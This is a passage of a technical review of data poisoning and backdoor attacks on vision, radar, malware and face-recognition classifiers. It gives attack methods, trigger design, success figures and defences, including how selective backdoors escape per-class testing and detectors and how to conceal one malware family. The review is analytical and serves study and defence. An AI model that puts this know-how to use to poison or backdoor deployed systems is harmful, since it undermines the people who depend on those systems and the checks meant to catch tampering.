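These percentages are hard to interpret because Jagielski and colleagues don't report how a clean model did on the same images. A clean ResNet-18 gets about 8% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so if they counted every wrong answer, 7.2% would be no worse than normal. Geiping and colleagues count only answers in the destination class, which a clean model would give about 1% of the time. If Jagielski and colleagues did the same, the poison caused most of the 7.2%. Even then, a high percentage on a cluster of ambiguous images might have little to do with the poison.

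The attacker also had all 30 images while making the poison. Jagielski and colleagues say that such attacks harm only the images they were made for. Hiding an aircraft type requires an attack that also works on new images. Huang and colleagues tried a class-wide version of their own attack, optimising the poison against random samples of birds held out from training. It raised the error on birds by only a few percentage points. They suggest that targeting so many images places too many constraints on the poison.

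The correctly labelled images of the class probably resist as well, as they do when an attacker uses wrong labels.

Mislabeled poisons work better than correctly labeled ones. In the small CIFAR-10 network that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, about 120 mislabeled examples raised the error on unseen images from the five worst-hit clusters by 33 percentage points. The five most effective clean-label attacks on clusters used 500 poisons each and fooled the model on 38% of images that the attacker already had. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, and one figure is the best five of 100 while the other is the best five of 24. Still, an attacker who can influence labels has little reason to keep them correct unless someone will check them.

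### Which images are easy to attack

An average success rate for single images can also exaggerate the threat to a class. The score that Xu and colleagues used to find the most resistant images, those that clean models recognise throughout training, is ergodic prediction accuracy:

$$EPA=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

This score is the share of correct answers for image $x_t$ over M training runs, checked after each of N passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes each. The attacks then targeted the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, trying all nine possible destination classes for each image.

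For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 94% of the time on the low-scoring images and 47% on the high-scoring ones. Some of the easily attacked images are ones the model would have misclassified anyway. Clean models recognised one car image in under 3% of checks, for example, and attacks on it succeeded 98.6% of the time. Replacing one wrong answer with another does almost no target damage. Someone hiding an aircraft needs the model to miss the photographs it normally recognises, which are the hardest to attack. The 47% rate was also measured with a separate set of poisons made for each image.

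The amount of poison matters more for these resistant images. For dogs, an easy class to attack, success was above 96% in both groups when 1% of the training set was poison. At 0.1%, it fell to 66% for low-scoring images and 26% for high-scoring ones. Success also depends on the destination class. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest destination and 93% for the easiest.

Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders use the score to find vulnerable images before anyone attacks them. The score separates the extremes well, but on 200 randomly chosen airplane images its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it failed to rank the victims consistently, and in one test the low-scoring images were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small classes, which have 500 training images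 each, the same number as the victim type in the aircraft example.

The finished model's confidence does not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. In one comparison of two groups of airplanes, clean models were over 99.8% confident on average in both groups, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on one and 91% on the other.

### Images with captions

Some models learn from pictures with captions instead of pictures with class labels. Such a model has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. In a common form of training, called contrastive learning, the model receives a batch of pairs and has to match each image to its own caption. If $u_i$ is the vector for image i and $v_j$ the vector for caption j, the probability it gives to that match is

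$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

where τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes close matches from poor ones. Training raises p(i | i), the probability of the correct pair. To classify a new photograph, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a fighter aircraft", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

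A caption therefore serves as a label. If someone posts photographs of a fighter jet with captions about an airliner, training moves the image vectors for the fighter towards the text vectors for the airliner. The attacker doesn't need to make hidden changes to the pixels. A person comparing a picture with its caption would see the mismatch, but people rarely check collections of millions of pairs this way.

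Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a chosen image with captions naming the destination class. As few as three of these poisoned pairs in a collection of three million could make the model misclassify the image. The victim image itself was in the training data, which helps explain why so few were enough.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to whole classes by pairing captions about one class with images of another. A text search for the first class then returned pictures of the second. This resembles ordinary relabelling, and the balance between correct and incorrect labels probably matters here too. A collection of three million pairs might include only a few dozen correctly captioned photographs of a rare aircraft, so a few dozen false captions would match them in number.

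## Failures that appear only when a chosen mark is present

A model with a backdoor recognises the victim type in ordinary photographs and misses it only when the trigger is in the picture. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the aircraft classifier by adding 100 photographs to the training data that show the victim type with a yellow square on the tail, and labelling them as airliners. The 500 ordinary photographs of the type keep their correct labels.

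Without the square, 100 wrong labels against 500 correct ones would do little harm, but the square lets the model fit all 600 images by learning that it means "airliner". The marked images form a new subpopulation that the model can easily separate from the rest, and it contains no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. A backdoor can therefore work even when correctly labelled examples of the victim class far outnumber the poisoned ones.

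### BadNets

The idea comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on private test data. The attacker is the person training the network, and so has much more control over training than most data poisoners do.

Their first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 possible ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to read one digit as the other when the pixel was bright. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to make the intended misreading on at most 0.09% of marked digits. Poisoned images amounting to 10% of the training set were enough. In another version, the network learned to read every marked digit as the next one up, and some filters in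 its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

Researchers trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs so that it would read a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign. The mark was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Accuracy (%) | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, unmarked | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
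| Speed-limit signs, unmarked | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs, unmarked | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Recall on unmarked stop signs, the victim class, barely changed. Recall on speed-limit signs, the destination class, fell by 4 to 12 points. Gu and colleagues don't discuss this drop because they judge the models by average accuracy. A tester who compared classes might have questioned the speed-limit results but would have seen no problem with the stop signs.

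BadNets tested its backdoor on a real stop sign near the researchers' office, using a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified the sign in a photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is a single photograph, so it shows only that a physical trigger can work.

A mark can also cause errors by covering part of the object. When Gu and colleagues added the yellow square to signs, the accuracy of a model trained on clean data fell from 90% to 82%. A model backdoored to give any marked sign a random wrong label scored 1.3% on the same kind of image, so the poison caused most of its errors.

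The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took the network with the random-error backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a developer who downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model built from a network without the backdoor. When the attacker amplified the neurons that responded to the mark 20-fold before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on unmarked ones.

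### Any object, or only one class

*DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes them with a rule φ that turns the true label into the one the attacker wants. For an image x of class y and a trigger Δ, the poisoned model f gives

$$f(x)=y,\qquad f(x+\Delta)=\phi(y)$$

If φ always returns "airliner", the classifier labels any aircraft with the square as an airliner. In a backdoor on a single class, φ returns "airliner" for the victim type and the true label for everything else, so the square has no effect on other aircraft.

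The 100 marked photographs described above would not reliably produce the second kind of failure. Every marked image has the label "airliner", so the model can learn to respond to the square alone. An attacker who wants to limit the effect can add marked photographs of other types with their correct labels, so that only the square and the victim type together reliably predict the false label. Gu and colleagues labelled only marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, but they don't report what the same marks did to warning signs.

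*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) makes a similar distinction between poison taken from one class and poison taken from every class except the destination. Its experiments replace honest images of the destination class with poisoned ones, so the number of images under each label stays the same. If an attacker replaced 10% of 1,250 airliner images with marked fighters, the 125 poisoned images would make up 0.25% of the training set, and counting the labels would not reveal them.

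Measuring recall for each class doesn't reveal either kind of backdoor if the test images are clean. Let m be the share of the victim's test images that carry the trigger. Then

$$\text{measured recall}=(1-m)\,r_{clean}+m\,r_{marked}$$

An independently collected test set will almost never contain a mark that the attacker invented, so the share of marked images, m, is zero, and adding more test images doesn't help. If the attacker chose a mark that some aircraft already carry, such as a squadron's insignia, m might be 1%. If recall is 90% on unmarked images and 10% on marked ones, the measured recall would then be 89.2%.

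Even for a tester who guessed the right mark, a backdoor that works on only one class is harder to notice than one that works on every class. If the backdoor worked on any aircraft, adding the yellow square to every test image would make the model label nearly all of them as airliners. If it worked only on the victim type, the square would affect 1% of the images, and an unpoisoned model already gets 8% wrong. The tester would have to check the results for the marked images class by class. Some defences instead try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model.

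### Object detectors

Poisoned training data can make an object detector give an object the wrong name, draw its box in the wrong place, draw no box around it, or report objects that aren't there.

*BadDet* (2022) described four of these attacks. One makes the detector report a false object at the trigger, another changes the predicted class of the object next to the trigger, and a third changes the predicted class of every object in the image. The fourth makes the detector miss objects of one chosen class when they carry the trigger, which is the closest to hiding a type of aircraft. For this attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some objects of that class in the training images and removes their boxes from the annotations. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) extends the fourth attack to objects of any class, and includes examples with a printed patch on a pair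 of scissors and a mobile phone.

In *AnywhereDoor* (2025), the attacker trains the detector together with a second program that produces a different trigger for each effect the attacker wants. The attacker can then choose which class to attack once the detector is in use. To do this, the attacker must control the training process as well as the data.

Most of these experiments insert the trigger by editing image files. According to *BadDet+* (2026), earlier research found that these synthetic triggers transfer poorly to real objects such as traffic signs, and that adding photographs of physical triggers to the training data helps. One reason is that a patch on a vehicle shrinks in the image as the camera moves away, so *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) scales the trigger to the size of each object during poisoning. Other researchers have used clothing as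 the trigger. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the first physical backdoor attack on a detector used a T-shirt.

### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

The TNO researchers chose a patch attack because an opponent could attach a patch to a tank, whereas editing images inside a protected military system would be much harder. Liezenga and colleagues built their dataset, MilCivVeh, from public sources. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most photographs were taken from the ground, and the objects are larger in the frame than they often are in operational images.

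Researchers adapted the BadDet attack that renames every object in an image. They blended a colourful patch into the top left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then retrained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, using nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels wide in images of 320 by 320 pixels. The poisoning rates are shares of all the training images, and the ranges cover the nine patch sizes.

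| Model | Poisoning rate | Average F1, clean images | Attack success, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

This attack mostly failed as a backdoor, because at the poisoning rates where it succeeded on a large share of patched images, the model had become visibly worse on clean ones. The original attack had reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two datasets of everyday photographs with 30% poison.

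Liezenga and colleagues also found that the models often labelled clean images as military trucks, sometimes more often than patched images. They suspect that the wrong labels caused the errors and that the patch contributed little. Patch size had no clear relation to success, which supports this explanation. For YOLOv10 at 30%, the smallest patch had the highest success rate. The same problem affects Dahme's vehicle-sound experiment, where the model failed with or without the trigger. An attack success rate on marked images is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the rate on unmarked images is much lower.

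They nonetheless conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the attack. Their results better support the narrower claim that mislabelling 30% or 40% of a small dataset damages a detector trained on it. This damage is closer to the failure without a trigger, which they had set aside because testing would reveal it. A quick look at the data would probably also reveal the mislabelling. If 20% of the images are mislabelled, a person who checks 20 random images has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one mislabelled image.

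### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find patches in training images before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs unusual patterns badly, so a patch should leave a small area of high error. AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image, averages the error inside it and keeps the highest average. It flags the image if that value is high compared with the errors on a set of clean images.

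They tested it on MilCivVeh and on MS COCO and VOC2007, two standard collections of everyday photographs. Each test set held every image twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch at a random position. The scores are AUCs.

| Method | MS COCO | VOC2007 | MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | not tested |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
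| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

PAD is a method for locating and removing patches. It was so slow that Liezenga and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of MS COCO and a quarter of VOC2007. PaDiM is a method for finding defects in manufactured products. Three other defect detectors scored about 0.5 on MS COCO, probably because photographs of streets and fields vary far more than photographs of identical parts. TRACE is a method for finding triggers from a trained detector's behavior, and its own developers reported its figures.

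AutoDetect's advantage depends on the size of the patch. On MS COCO, its AUC was at least 0.93 for patches of 25 pixels or more, 0.80 for 20 pixels and about 0.5 for 10 pixels. Shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised the AUC for 10-pixel patches only to 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model effectively, but the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate for YOLOv10 at 30%. A picture of a banana was also harder to detect than the other two patches they tried, which had stronger contrasts.

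Test sets in which half the images are poisoned also make a detector look more useful than it would be on a real collection. AutoDetect classified 95% of the VOC2007 images correctly. Suppose it misclassified 5% of both clean and poisoned images, and 500 of the 50,000 aircraft photographs carried a patch. It would flag 475 of them along with 2,475 clean photographs, so about five out of six flagged images would be harmless. A person would still have 2,950 photographs to check instead of 50,000.

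AutoDetect needs some clean images from the same field for comparison, but 99 were enough for MilCivVeh. Liezenga and colleagues did not test whether removing the flagged images would repair a poisoned detector. They used only digital patches and call for datasets with physical patches in realistic military scenes.

### Radar and overhead images

Military users also identify vehicles and ships with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes recorded along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed image. SAR images are grainy. Reflections from many small surfaces interfere with each other and produce speckle, which researchers often model with a gamma distribution. If the average brightness of an area is μ, the standard deviation is

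$$\sigma=\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where L is the shape parameter of the distribution. At L = 1, the noise is as large as the signal, so a person would struggle to see a pattern that changed the brightness by a tenth. A network could still learn the pattern if it appeared in many training images, because the speckle changes from image to image and the pattern does not.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, study this problem in federated learning. Malicious participants add a trigger to some of their own radar images and change the labels to the destination class. Honest participants' updates already vary a lot because of speckle, so a server that looks for unusual updates may reject honest participants or miss malicious ones. Their defence compares the frequencies in different participants'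 updates, retrains the model on images with realistic speckle and gives suspicious participants less weight. On radar images of military vehicles from the public MSTAR collection and of ships from OpenSARShip, the defence lowered the backdoor's success rate more than existing defences did and kept higher accuracy on clean images. The trigger is a pattern blended or pasted into the image data, which is easier to control than a physical object.

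A physical radar trigger would have to reflect radar in the right way. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates metal corner reflectors on and around a tank to make an unpoisoned model misclassify it. This is an evasion attack, but similar reflectors could in principle serve as a trigger. A reflector's echo changes with the direction of the radar, which makes this difficult, and the *SAIPAS* attack was designed to work from many angles.

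An attacker may not need to change the vehicle at all. In MSTAR, the vehicle is always in the centre of the image, and models often learn to recognise the background instead. A model that scores 99% on MSTAR may therefore depend on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the vehicle. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tests poisoning that makes a barely visible change to the background and leaves the vehicle's pixels alone. Because models can depend on the background, such attacks could look more powerful in the laboratory than they would be in the field, where the background changes.

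*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review, describes an older experiment on overhead photographs of land use. The trigger was a white patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the top left corner of the image, which shows a golf course in the review's example. Each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so a physical version would be a sheet roughly 7.5 metres across. An attacker could easily lay out such a sheet but couldn't control where the edges of the photograph fall, so a practical trigger would have to work anywhere in the image, or at least anywhere near the object.

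### Malware that protects only its author

The clearest evidence for a selective backdoor comes from malware detection. Malware authors can often submit files that end up in a classifier's training data, for example through VirusTotal. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, observe that a malware author who does this has little reason to protect anyone else's malware. A backdoor that hides only the malware author's own programs should also be harder to find.

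They worked with 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. A family is a group of similar malicious programs, and they used it as a stand-in for an author. The classifier had only two classes, so the attacked family was a subpopulation without its own label. The trigger was a set of software features, such as permissions and function calls, that the attacker adds to an app. Yang and colleagues chose the features m by minimising

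$$\lambda_1 l_T+\lambda_2 l_R+\lambda_3 l_B+\lambda_4\|m\|_1$$

The first term is low when the classifier labels the author's marked programs benign. The second is low when it still labels other marked malware malicious, and the third is low when it labels marked benign apps benign. The last term keeps the trigger small. Since the trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, the attacker improves each in turn on a local copy.

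The poison was about 100 harmless apps, 0.1% of the training set, with the trigger added and their correct "benign" labels kept. They presumably teach the classifier to treat the trigger's features as a sign of a harmless app. The attacker picked features for which this is enough to get its own malware classified as benign, but usually not other malware.

Yang and colleagues first changed only the list of features the classifier reads. For three families, they also restricted the trigger to features they could add with code taken from real apps. The table gives the share of marked malware the classifier missed, counting only programs a clean model caught.

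| Family | Own malware, features only | Other malware, features only | Own malware, real code | Other malware, real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

Across the ten families tested with features only, the classifier missed 74% to 98% of the malware author's marked apps. F1 on unmarked apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. Checking recall on each family separately would probably not have revealed the failure, because it occurs only when the mark is present.

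One family's trigger, when added to malware from other families, also hid 66% of it. Yang and colleagues found that the least selective triggers belonged to families that resembled other malware. This fits the earlier finding that poison stays confined to a group only if the model can distinguish that group from others.

In the main experiments, the defender had no earlier samples of the author's malware family. When Yang and colleagues added two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled, to the training data, the classifier still missed at least 88% of the marked programs in the three families they tested. Correctly labelled examples without the trigger do little to counter a backdoor, but they are the main obstacle to ordinary relabelling.

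The narrower effect also made the backdoor harder to detect. One defence, MNTD, trains a classifier on thousands of clean and poisoned models to tell them apart. Its AUC was 0.96 for models with a backdoor for all malware, but only 0.52 to 0.55 for those with selective backdoors.

An aircraft's owner would find it harder than a malware author to trigger the failure reliably, because code added to an app produces the same features every time, while a mark on an airframe looks different in each photograph and may be out of view. The detection problem is similar, though, because in both cases the defender has to guess which group the attacker chose. Yang and colleagues suggest searching for a backdoor in one malware family at a time, but note that a malware author could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with a different trigger for each.

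## Face recognition that misses one person

In a surveillance system that identifies faces, each class is a person. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, let users alter their own photographs before posting them online. If a company later collects those photographs and trains a face recogniser on them, the recogniser should fail to identify the user. The user is both the attacker and the victim class. The altered photographs still carry the user's real name, so they are clean-label poison.

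### From a photograph to a match

Most face recognisers work in the way that Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, describe. The system finds the face in a photograph, crops it and passes it to a neural network called a feature extractor, which turns it into a vector. Photographs of the same person get similar vectors, and photographs of different people get different ones. The system's owner runs named photographs through the extractor and stores the vectors in a reference database. If f is the extractor and $x_q$ a new photograph, the system returns the name attached to the stored photograph

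$$\hat{g}=\arg\max_{g}\;\cos\big(f(x_q),\,f(x_g)\big)$$

Many systems also set a minimum similarity and report no match below it.

Training an extractor takes millions of labelled faces, so many owners buy or license one. They can then add a person using a few photographs, without further training. One person's photographs barely influence the extractor, but they may be the only source of that person's stored vectors.

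Suppose a street camera photographs a woman, and the new picture has a similarity of 0.8 to an ordinary photograph of her and 0.4 to the closest photograph of anyone else. If she has altered all her stored photographs so that their similarity to the new picture is 0.2, the system will give the other person's name, or no name if it requires a similarity of at least 0.5. Some owners instead train a small classifier on the vectors. It learns to associate her name with the altered vectors, so it assigns her real face to whoever is closest.

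In a system that covers 530 people equally, missing her every time would lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.2 points.

### Fawkes

Fawkes comes from the University of Chicago. As Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, explain, the program picks another person whose vectors are far from the user's. For each of the user's photographs x, it takes a photograph $x_T$ of that person and searches for a small change δ that solves

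$$\min_{\delta}\;Dist\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Φ is the user's own copy of a feature extractor, and ρ limits how visible the change can be. The calculation resembles feature collision, but Fawkes alters many photographs of one person so that the recogniser will also fail on future photographs. The other person need not be in the owner's database, because Fawkes only aims to move the user's stored vectors away from their real position. But someone else's vectors must be closer to that position than the user's stored ones, so the method works better in larger databases. Protection rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

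Shan and colleagues assume that the owner collects photographs in bulk, wants to recognise many people rather than find one, and gets mostly altered photographs of the user. In most of their tests, the owner trains a classification layer on top of an existing extractor. They report a protection rate (the share of the user's unaltered test photographs that the model gets wrong) of 100% when the user and the owner had the same extractor. With different extractors it was at least 95%, but only after they had made the user's extractor less sensitive to small changes so that the alterations also worked on other extractors. With a fake extra identity, protection stayed above 80% even when half of the training photographs were unaltered.

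They also tested three commercial services on photographs of one of the researchers, uploading 50 and testing with another 32. When the alterations came from the less sensitive extractor, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++ all failed to recognize the researcher in every test photograph. With ordinary alterations, Azure still failed on all of the test photographs, but Rekognition failed on only 34% and Face++ on none.

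### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that high-performance systems don't train on each person's photographs, and that 50 reference photographs are far too few for a realistic test. LowKey assumes a fixed extractor that looks for the nearest match. It moves each photograph's vector away from its original position, in no particular direction. In slightly simplified form, the altered photograph x′ solves

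$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d_i(x')+d_i\big(G(x')\big)\Big]-\alpha\,\text{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

Here $d_i(z)$ is the squared distance between extractor i's vectors for the original photograph x and a photograph z, after LowKey has found, aligned and cropped the face in each. G blurs the photograph, LPIPS measures how different two images look, and α sets the weight of that difference. The sum covers four extractors, which makes the alteration more likely to work on an extractor outside the four. Without the blurred term, an owner could defeat the alteration by smoothing the photograph.

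Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered the reference photographs of 100 of the celebrities and measured how often the services recognised those people in new, unaltered photographs. The Amazon database also contained a million photographs of other people.

| New photographs recognised | Unaltered references | Fawkes | LowKey |
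|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match correct | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, correct name in top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match correct | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Police often work through a list of candidates, so the top-50 figure matters, and by that measure Fawkes gave almost no protection. These results come from a rival tool's developers, but they used Fawkes's own code at its strongest setting. Their test on 100 people is also better evidence than the earlier test on one.

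### Why the owner can wait

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Users must alter a photograph before they post it, and they can't change it once someone has copied it. Faces change slowly, so photographs remain useful for years, and the recogniser's owner can choose a training method later. The alteration therefore has to defeat every future recogniser. Once one works on the old photographs, the owner can ignore newer photographs with better alterations.

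In each test on FaceScrub, one person altered all of their training photographs, and the results were averaged over 20 people. With an older feature extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified 55% to 77% of the protected person's new photographs, depending on the tool used to alter the training photographs, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. The target damage, the difference between these rates, was 47 to 69 percentage points.

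The researchers then tested a defense for the owner. They ran the public tools on photographs of 265 other people and retrained the extractor on the altered and unaltered versions together, so that both versions of a face would get similar vectors. The error rate for people who used the tools fell to the level of the average person. The owner needed to be able to run the tools but didn't need to know how they worked.

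Waiting for a newer extractor also worked. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the extractor its developers had used to build it. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked on several older extractors but failed on MagFace, released a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but did little against CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images and released in the same month as LowKey, once the researchers had adapted CLIP to faces. The error rate was 16% with LowKey and about 8% with unaltered photographs.

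A separate experiment with ordinary ImageNet photographs showed the same decline over a longer period. The researchers altered test images to fool four networks available in 2015. A network from the end of that year classified 8% of the altered images correctly, while one from October 2020 got 57% right.

Users can't repair the damage by switching to a better tool. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on one extractor, but the error rate was 6% when a person had altered half of their photographs with the old version and half with the new one. This happens because one close match is enough to identify someone. In the street-camera example, if one stored photograph of the woman has a similarity of 0.8 to the new picture, it beats the other person's 0.4, however many altered photographs are stored beside it. In the experiments too, a single unaltered photograph removed much of the protection.

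This seems to contradict the 80% protection that Shan and colleagues reported with half of the photographs unaltered. But they had added a fake identity, and the owner in their test trained a classification layer, which is easier to fool than nearest-match search. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found error rates of at least 93% when the owner trained such a layer on a fixed extractor, and 73% to 77% with nearest-match search. Retraining on altered photographs defeated the tools in both cases.

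Owners can also look for altered photographs and discard them. A detector built by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found 99.8% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the others. Discarding a few good photographs does the owner little harm. Using the detector to find people who are trying to hide would work less well, because if one photograph in 1,000 were altered, about two-thirds of those it flagged would be unaltered.

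The experiments used curated data and a single protected user, which probably helped the owner. They also used faces that were already cropped and aligned, which helped the user because the alterations did not have to survive an unknown system's processing. The argument about timing does not depend on either simplification.

### The developers' answer and newer tests

In early 2021, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, Fawkes's developers reported evidence that Azure's training included a countermeasure to Fawkes, and they updated the program. By then hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded it, and the update could not protect photos they had already posted. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told UChicago CS, the computer science department's news service, that he expected short-term countermeasures but also expected such tools to have a lasting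 role.

Wenger and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on Fawkes, are less optimistic in their later survey. They find that no existing tool gives long-term protection, and that an owner who keeps adapting may eventually defeat any tool that alters reference photographs. They suggest looking for alterations with mathematical guarantees, or having social media platforms alter everyone's photographs. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested a method that platforms could use. A recogniser trained on the altered photographs recognised only 8% of the protected people's test photographs. Platforms could also alter pictures posted by friends, but an owner could still store the altered copies and wait for a way to defeat the alterations.

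Tests of Fawkes and LowKey on the newest recognisers are scarce. *AuraMask* (2026) compares its own photo filters with both tools, but on ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet, all from 2018 or earlier. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) reconstructs faces from the vectors of photographs altered by Fawkes at its medium setting, and reports that a second recogniser often still matched them to the same person. The vectors evidently retained much of the person's identity.

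Most recent research concerns tools that alter the photograph to be identified rather than the reference photographs. These tools use evasion rather than poisoning, but they have similar weaknesses. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy in which the system's owner adds each newly recognised photograph to the reference database. Altered photographs of one person tend to resemble each other, so each addition makes the next photograph easier to recognise. Against this strategy, one leading tool protected fewer than 20% of photographs.

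Laboratory tests can also overstate protection by skipping a step that real systems perform. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that tests of evasion tools since 2022 have usually fed the recogniser a whole photograph or a roughly cropped face, without aligning it. When they added alignment, a standard attack lost 56% of its measured protection, and 90% to 98% on three modern recognisers not used to make the alterations. The researchers' own attack lost 7%, and 20% to 69% on those three recognisers. LowKey avoids this flaw because its calculation includes alignment.

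### Glasses and hats as triggers

A face recogniser can also have a backdoor triggered by something a person wears. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an early experiment in which a particular pair of glasses made a poisoned model identify the wearer as someone else. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven physical objects as triggers, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. The attacks could be highly successful, but success depended on where the object was on the face, because the models relied on certain facial features.

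Later work has tried to identify the trigger in a trained model. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) listed the five objects most likely to be the trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The list included the real trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying objects by brute force.

Someone avoiding identification would find it harder to plant a backdoor than to plant altered reference photographs. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to corrupt the training of the network or classifier, and adding photographs to a finished system's database would not do that.

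### Privacy and policing

One argument for these tools is that companies build recognisers from people's photographs without their consent. Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion photographs from the web to build one. Wenger told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that UChicago CS reprinted, that regulation might help in the long run but companies would still exploit loopholes, and that tools like Fawkes give people some power. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are also concerned about privacy, but they think the tools may reduce it, because people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline may post them, believing they are safe. They favour laws restricting face recognition.

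The same alteration could help a wanted person avoid identification. The University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* says that Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by law enforcement. That is true of a database of arrest or driving-licence photographs, which the suspect can't alter. According to Wenger and colleagues, the FBI's database covers nearly 200 million US residents, largely because the FBI has access to licence photographs. But they also note that American police departments have used Clearview, which takes its reference photographs from the web. A suspect's altered photographs could matter in that case.

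Even so, the tools are poorly suited to a fugitive. They work best when the owner of the face recognition system collects millions of faces and has no special interest in any of them. But police looking for a suspect can seek out an unaltered photograph from a relative, an employer or an old arrest. Someone with no arrest record and few photographs online would benefit more.

Other people in the database may also be harmed. If a system always returns the nearest name, then when it misses the protected person it identifies them as someone else, who could come under suspicion. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge this risk and take no position on whether people should use the tools. Requiring a minimum similarity for a match reduces the risk, because the system can then report no match.

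## How poisoned data could reach defence systems and what has been documented

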